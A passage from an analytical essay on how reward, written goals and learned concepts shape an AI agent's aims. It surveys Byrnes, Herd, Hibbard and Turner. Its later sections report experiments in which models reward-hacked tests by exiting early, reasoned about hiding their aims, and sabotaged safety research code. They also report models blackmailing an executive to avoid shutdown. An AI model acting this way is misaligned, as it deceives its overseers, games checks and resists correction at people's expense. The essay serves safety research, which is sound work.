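This measure falls to 0 once the person finds the recipe. A two-ingredient potion had 12 possible sequences, so after six different failures the measure is 0.5, while ordinary learning progress is still 0. The measure explained people's choices better than ordinary learning progress did, although their strategies varied.

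This partly answers Byrnes's objection about slow learners, since an agent can make steady progress without visible improvement. But the agent has to know the possibilities and remember which it has tried, and a finch can't work through a list of every possible song.

The result fits an intrinsic reward for hidden progress, but it also fits planning. After six different failures, the next new sequence has a one in six chance of working, compared with one in 12 at the start. A person who only wanted to make potions, and could work out these odds, would take them into account without finding progress rewarding.

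The game also partly supports the strong claim, because people learned the recipes using only a check on whether each attempt had worked. Some seem to have reasoned about what they had learned. A four-ingredient potion that combined two simpler recipes took about 17 attempts on average, compared with 22 for one that didn't. But Molinaro and colleagues also describe people as rewarding themselves for reaching the goals they set, and the results don't rule out that this reward helped them learn.

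## Giving an agent its goals by hand or through reward

The last of reward's five roles is to form an agent's long-term aims. A designer who writes down a goal instead of using reward has to build that goal into the agent, and the agent has to interpret it as the designer intended.

### Goals that need concepts the agent lacks

Cook could set his bicycle's direction because he had chosen the numbers it worked with, and one of them was its heading. A goal like "help people" is harder to install. If an agent builds its world model from scratch, as Byrnes thinks human brains do, the model at first contains nothing that stands for a person, let alone for helping one. By the time it does, as Byrnes explains in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, the model is a mess of unlabelled items that refer to one another, and the designer has to find the ones that stand for the goal.

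Reward avoids this difficulty. A designer can press a button whenever a robot does something helpful, without knowing how the robot represents people. The learning rule then attaches value to whatever in the world model seems to have led to the reward. Byrnes thinks people may build powerful agents this way because it would work and they may not find an alternative. He also thinks it is an awful method, because the designer can't easily tell what the agent has learned to value.

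Timing makes the problem worse. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes divides the training of an advanced agent into three periods:

1. The Path of Incompetence. The agent is not yet capable enough to interfere with the tools that its designers use to inspect and change its motives.
2. The Fraught Valley. The agent could undermine those tools, but it doesn't yet have the motives that would stop it from doing so.
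3. The Trail of Corrigibility. The agent understands how its designers built it and endorses the design. (A corrigible agent accepts correction from people.)

Designers can't avoid the valley by installing good motives at the start, because the agent doesn't yet have the concepts that define those motives. Byrnes suggests narrowing the valley from both sides. Designers could prolong the first period by making their tools harder to corrupt. They could also teach the agent early about the things that good motives refer to and delay teaching it about itself, or write some key parts of the world model by hand. He calls the task "a terrifying awful mess", but doesn't consider success impossible.

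Byrnes doesn't estimate the valley's width, which must depend on the order in which an agent learns things. A robot that learned everything by acting might become a skilled planner before it understood what people want. A language model is trained on millions of sentences containing the word "help" before it can carry out any long plan, so its valley may be much narrower.

### Choosing a goal the agent already understands

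In *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, Herd (2024) proposes training an agent by any method until it has robust concepts, then stopping the training and choosing which of those concepts will serve as its goals. Herd compares this to explaining kindness to an alien. Someone could show the alien many examples of people helping each other, but it might take these as examples of something more like charity, with a negative connotation. Reading the alien's mind and signaling "that!" when it thought of kindness would be more reliable, as would simply using the word if the alien knew some English.

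Herd describes three versions of the proposal:

- Byrnes suggested one for agents that learn from reward. The designers find the activity in the network that represents a concept, then set the critic to value it, overwriting what reward had taught the critic to value.
- John Wentworth suggested "retargeting the search". If a network trained on prediction turns out to contain a process that searches for ways to reach a goal, the designers find that process and point it at a concept they have chosen.
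- With an agent built around a language model, the designers write the goal in ordinary words.

People already use written goals every day. The other two versions depend on interpretability, the study of what the activity inside a network represents. Herd expects even the best interpretability methods to be imperfect.

Herd argues that learned concepts make better goals than any built through reward, because prediction gives an agent more information than reward does. But the designers could still choose badly. The agent's concept of human flourishing might differ from theirs, or fit present circumstances and fail in new ones. If the network keeps learning, the goal's meaning can also change after they choose it. He therefore favours modest goals. In 2024 he wouldn't have trusted a language model to understand "human flourishing" in every context, but he thought it could understand that a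 certain team must always be able to shut it down.

One of Herd's readers objected that reinforcement learning may also select goals from what a language model has learned. According to a more precise comment on Byrnes's essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, text prediction gives the model a range of possible behaviour, reward selects some of it, and the selected behaviour implies goals only weakly. This seems right, and it makes the two methods less different than they appear. Designers who use reward leave the goal to be inferred from examples instead of writing it down. Some systems combine the two methods, such as Anthropic's constitutional AI, where the developers write principles in ordinary language and the model learns to follow them through reward. Because it still relies on reward, Herd doesn't count it as an alternative.

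Byrnes describes another combination, which he thinks brains use. The agent learns to make several assessments of each plan, such as how much food it will lead to, and a short fixed formula turns these assessments into a single value. Suppose a plan scores 0.9 for food. If the formula multiplies this by 10 when the animal is hungry and by −5 when it is full, the plan is worth 9 before dinner and −4.5 after it, without the animal relearning anything. Byrnes would like people to be able to change an AI's goals as immediately as a driver turns a car's wheels, but he admits that he hasn't worked out which assessments to use or how to train them.

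Written instructions support the weak claim, because nobody has to write a reward function for each new goal. They don't support the middle or strong claim, because giving an agent a goal doesn't teach it the skill to reach that goal, and language models learned to follow instructions partly through reward.

### Whether people can write down what they value

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people can't adequately describe their values with any set of rules. He cites experiments in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed women. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected, and many happily explained why they had chosen it. People also have several value systems that conflict, and their quick judgements may differ from their considered ones.

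Hibbard compares teaching an AI human values to machine translation. Programs that followed rules written by expert linguists translated poorly because language has too many special cases, while programs that learned statistically from large samples of real language did better. He concludes that an AI should learn human values statistically too. But this creates what he calls a chicken-and-egg problem, because learning human values takes a powerful AI, and a powerful AI isn't safe without them.

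His solution is to build the agent in two stages. The first stage only learns a model of the world, including the people in it, and takes no actions. The second stage acts, and judges each possible future by asking the modelled people to score it from 0 to 1. If $D$ is the set of people and $u_d$ is the score from person $d$, the value of a future $z$ is

$$U(z) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} u_d(z)$$

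If three people give a future scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, that future is worth 0.6. The agent could raise this to 1 by changing the people so that they approved of everything. To prevent this, Hibbard calculates $u_d$ from the values people had before the agent began to act. He knew of the danger from his own 2001 proposal to reward an AI for signs of human happiness. He later accepted that such an AI might alter people to make them look happier.

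The analogy with translation has held up well. Language models learned both translation and much about human values by predicting text, mostly before anyone let them act. That eases the chicken-and-egg problem, though a model can predict what people would approve of without being motivated by it. Hibbard's argument is also stronger against a list of rules than against an instruction in ordinary words, because a short instruction can rely on what the model has learned about what people usually mean.

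Richard Loosemore's *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* makes the opposite complaint, that reward can't govern a whole mind. He accepts that it works for small tasks with a clear signal. But a student may endure years of poverty at college before getting a good job, and it is hard to see how that reward could reinforce decisions made a decade earlier. Someone solving a maths problem also doesn't choose L'Hôpital's rule, a method from calculus, because they once tried it at random and enjoyed the result. Psychologists who explained behaviour by reward kept adding mechanisms to handle such cases. Loosemore thinks those mechanisms eventually accounted for all the behaviour, so reward no longer explained anything.

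A reader replied that Loosemore had described the psychology of the 1930s. A modern agent predicts future reward by whatever method works, and it isn't limited to the short term. Loosemore also predicted that the computation needed would grow exponentially, so that learning to cook a meal would take all the computing power in the local cluster of galaxies, which now looks far too pessimistic. His point about the other mechanisms has held up better, since Byrnes likewise thinks that language models get most of their ability from predicting text.

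Loosemore believes that designers could prevent an AI from seeking power by adding a top-level goal that limits how it may pursue its other goals. The same reader asked how anyone would program that, and whether using the queen or taking the opponent's pieces in chess would count as too powerful. The designer needs the agent to have a concept of power already, so Loosemore's solution has the same problem that Byrnes described.

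### What reward leaves in the agent

A designer who uses reward also has to know which aims it will produce. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that an agent trained with reward will not usually come to want reward. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that came before it, such as "if there is rubbish ahead, grab it". The robot wasn't thinking about the button, so the presses don't strengthen any thought about it.

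Later, the robot works out what the button does. It can predict that if it pressed the button, it would become a robot that presses buttons and the rubbish would stay on the floor. Since it cares about rubbish, it doesn't press the button. According to Turner, people who avoid addictive drugs reason in much the same way.

There are textbook proofs that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the most reward, but they generally assume that the agent keeps trying every action. As Turner points out, a real robot that did this would soon destroy itself.

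The main objection is that training favours whatever earns the most reward, and wanting reward may earn more than wanting the task. Suppose the person with the button can't see under the sofa. A robot that wants a tidy room carries everything to the bin and finishes in time to earn its reward in 90% of attempts, while a robot that wants reward pushes some of the rubbish under the sofa and earns it in 98%. Over many attempts, training should make hiding rubbish more common. A defender of Turner can answer that the robot has to try hiding rubbish before reward can reinforce it, and that a robot that already wants a tidy room may never try.

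So whether an agent comes to seek reward depends a lot on what it is thinking about when training begins. Turner conceded in 2025 that this weakens his argument as it applies to language models, which have read about reward before they receive any. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He also distinguishes it from the reward hacking developers usually see, in which a model finds an unintended way to pass a test. A model can do this without caring about the reward. In one Anthropic experiment that tried to lead a model gradually towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in well under 1% of trials.

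Byrnes reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion about agents that plan with a world model while a separate routine keeps editing their values to match the reward. If the agent values a plan at 10 and the result earns a reward of −5, the routine lowers the value of whatever the agent had in mind. The routine doesn't understand the world, so it may lower the value of the wrong thing.

Whether the agent comes to want the reward signal itself depends partly on what it learns first. Suppose a child learns that sweets bring a reward of 10, and soon predicts 10 whenever sweets appear. Years later, the child learns that certain brain signals accompany the sweets. The reward and the prediction are both still 10, so there is no error to correct, and the idea of brain signals gains no value. The outcome also depends on timing, because the learning routine may give most credit to what comes just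 before the reward. Byrnes expects the agent to have a weak desire for reward alongside other desires, as most people do, but he regards the question as open.

In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx proposes a philosophical version of the idea, in which reward signals inform an agent about value but do not constitute it. On that view, when the bicycle's tilt sensor jams in the upright position, the resulting reward is false evidence of success.

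The choice of reward still matters. Byrnes notes that if the designers had swapped the rewards for winning and losing, AlphaZero would have become superb at losing. Turner argues only that designers can't infer an agent's aims from the reward function alone. They have to ask what the agent was doing and representing when it received the rewards.

### Competence at the wrong goal

An agent trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as an agent keeping its abilities in a new situation but pursuing the wrong goal. It differs from an ordinary failure to generalise, in which the agent stops acting competently.

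*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent trained in a toy environment, where it earned a reward for each box it opened and each box required a key. An agent that aimed to collect keys would therefore have done about as well in training as one that aimed to open boxes. At test time, the agent skilfully collected many keys, although most were no longer useful for opening boxes.

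The designers rewarded exactly what they wanted, but the problem arose because keys and boxes went together in training. Better planning wouldn't necessarily have helped, because a more competent agent with the wrong aim would just have collected keys faster.

An explicit goal of opening boxes would have avoided this mistake if the agent had a separate concept of an open box. But a network can also learn a concept from misleading examples. If every helpful act in its training also pleased somebody, its concept of helping may be a concept of pleasing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes the same comparison between learning from reward and learning from correct answers, where a model may rely on features that predict the answer only in training. Giving an agent a goal in words therefore avoids the risk of a misleading reward, but the agent may have learned the wrong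 meaning for those words.

### From cheating to sabotage

Reward hacking can also affect behaviour that nobody rewarded. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment on a language model that had already been trained to predict text. The researchers taught it ways to cheat on programming tests, either through additional documents or in its prompt. Then they trained it with reward on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed such cheating. One trick was to make the program exit early with a code that the testing software counts as success.

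As the researchers expected, the model learned to cheat. In tests outside that training, when asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its responses. When the researchers had it work on code for AI safety research, including code from the project itself, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Its training had never rewarded either behavior. Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

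In one remedy, the researchers kept the reward the same but told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. A plausible explanation is that cheating teaches a model to break rules more generally only when it goes against the model's instructions.

This is good evidence for Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever produced an action, since the same cheating, with the same reward, led to different motives. It also suggests that words can shape an agent's lasting aims even when training uses reward. But the researchers chose tasks that were easy to cheat on and supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, so the 12% figure doesn't show how often normal training goes wrong. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) adds that whether safety training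 increases or reduces harmful misalignment depends on the environment's design.

Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, since the reward function can respond only to what it detects. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, he gives the example of an AI trying to invent a better solar panel. If a single reward trains both the part that designs panels and the part that talks to people, the AI may choose its words to protect its project. He suggests training the second part with a separate reward for clear and honest communication. That would remove one motive to mislead people, though the new reward could still reinforce only what looked honest.

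### Whether a written objective is safer

Cook's early bicycle controllers did not learn from reward, yet they found ways to score well while riding badly. Similarly, one of EURISKO's heuristics took credit for other heuristics' discoveries. Byrnes argued more generally in 2026 that an agent that searches for the best way to meet a written objective will exploit the objective's flaws, just as an agent that learns from reward will, because both search and reward learning find whatever scores well.

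One of Byrnes's examples is a program that played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an endless board. An evolutionary algorithm had produced it by selecting for wins. The program requested moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed, and it won by default. The programmers could fix the problem, but Byrnes expects this kind of correction to fail with a system that can foresee and prevent it.

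Replacing the written objective with a trained network that scores outcomes doesn't help much. When researchers search for the image that a network classifies most confidently as a certain object, they can get something that looks like static. A sufficiently thorough search for plans that a network scores highly could find equally strange ones. On this argument, fixed objectives like those in LeCun's design are no safer, and Byrnes counts LeCun's project among the dangerous ones.

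The argument seems strong for agents that search hard and judge results by a formula. It applies less clearly to a language model that reads a goal in ordinary words, and Byrnes mostly excludes today's language models because he thinks they act largely by imitation. He does not conclude that reward is hopeless, since on his account people choose their actions by reward and search, and many of them care about others. He wants researchers to work out what kind of reward would make a machine care about others too.

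Another proposal from 2026 would do without reward altogether. The designers would train a model to predict text and answer questions, and then ask it which action people will consider best in hindsight. Another program would carry out the answer. The model would have no aims of its own, and since it would only predict, it would have no score to inflate. (Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" is a similar idea for a system that explains and predicts and doesn't pursue goals.)

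The proposal includes a test of whether a training method produces models that only predict. The experimenter asks the model whether a card will be a heart, after telling it that they will put the queen of hearts on the table if it answers "yes" and draw a card at random if it answers "no". A model that is trying to be right should answer "yes", because it will then always be right. According to the proposal, a model that only predicts should answer "no", because it expects to say "no" and a random card is a heart only 25% of the time. This reasoning is a little fragile, since a model that expected to say "yes" would also be correct to predict a heart.

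Real decisions can have the same circular form. If the model recommends an action that manipulates people into approving of it, they will later say it was the best one, which makes the prediction accurate. The proposal is to train the model on examples in which it could exploit such a loop but the right answer is the honest action. A person and several earlier versions of the model would check new examples. That might work, but it relies on a few examples generalising to situations that nobody foresaw, and that kind of generalisation failed with the keys and boxes.

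The proposal also depends on two abilities that, by its own account, researchers have not yet publicly worked out. The agent needs continual learning, so that new experience keeps changing the model, and a way to focus its learning on the current question without reward. Without these abilities, the agent would be limited largely to what it knew at the end of training. The proposal therefore supports none of the three claims, because it describes how one might give an agent safe aims without reward, but not yet how such an agent would acquire new skills.

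### Language models with goals in their prompts

Experiments on existing models show that a written goal can lead to harm as well. In June 2025 Anthropic published Agentic Misalignment, a set of tests on 16 models from several developers. In one test, the model managed email at a fictional company and had instructions to promote American competitiveness. The emails it read showed that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon, and that the same executive was having an affair.

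Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the rate but didn't bring it to zero. The goal was harmless, and nobody had used reward to train the models to pursue it. They apparently treated the goal as a reason to keep operating.

However, the written goal was only part of the cause. Many models also used blackmail when their goal didn't conflict with the company's plans and the only threat was replacement. All the models had been trained with reward, so the tests can't separate the effects of a written goal from the effects of aims learned through reward. To separate them, researchers would have to give the same goals to models that had learned to follow instructions only from demonstrations.

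The scenario was also artificial. The researchers designed it to leave the models few harmless ways to pursue their goal, and some models seem to have noticed. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only about 7% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. The models are also old by now, and developers have had plenty of time to train newer ones to avoid this behaviour.

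Francesca Gomez later repeated the blackmail scenario with ten models and found an average blackmail rate of about 39%. She then gave the models a channel for reporting concerns, with a guarantee that the company would pause its plans and an independent reviewer would investigate the concerns. The rate fell to about 1%. She had given the models an acceptable way to act on their goal without changing their training or improving the goal's wording.
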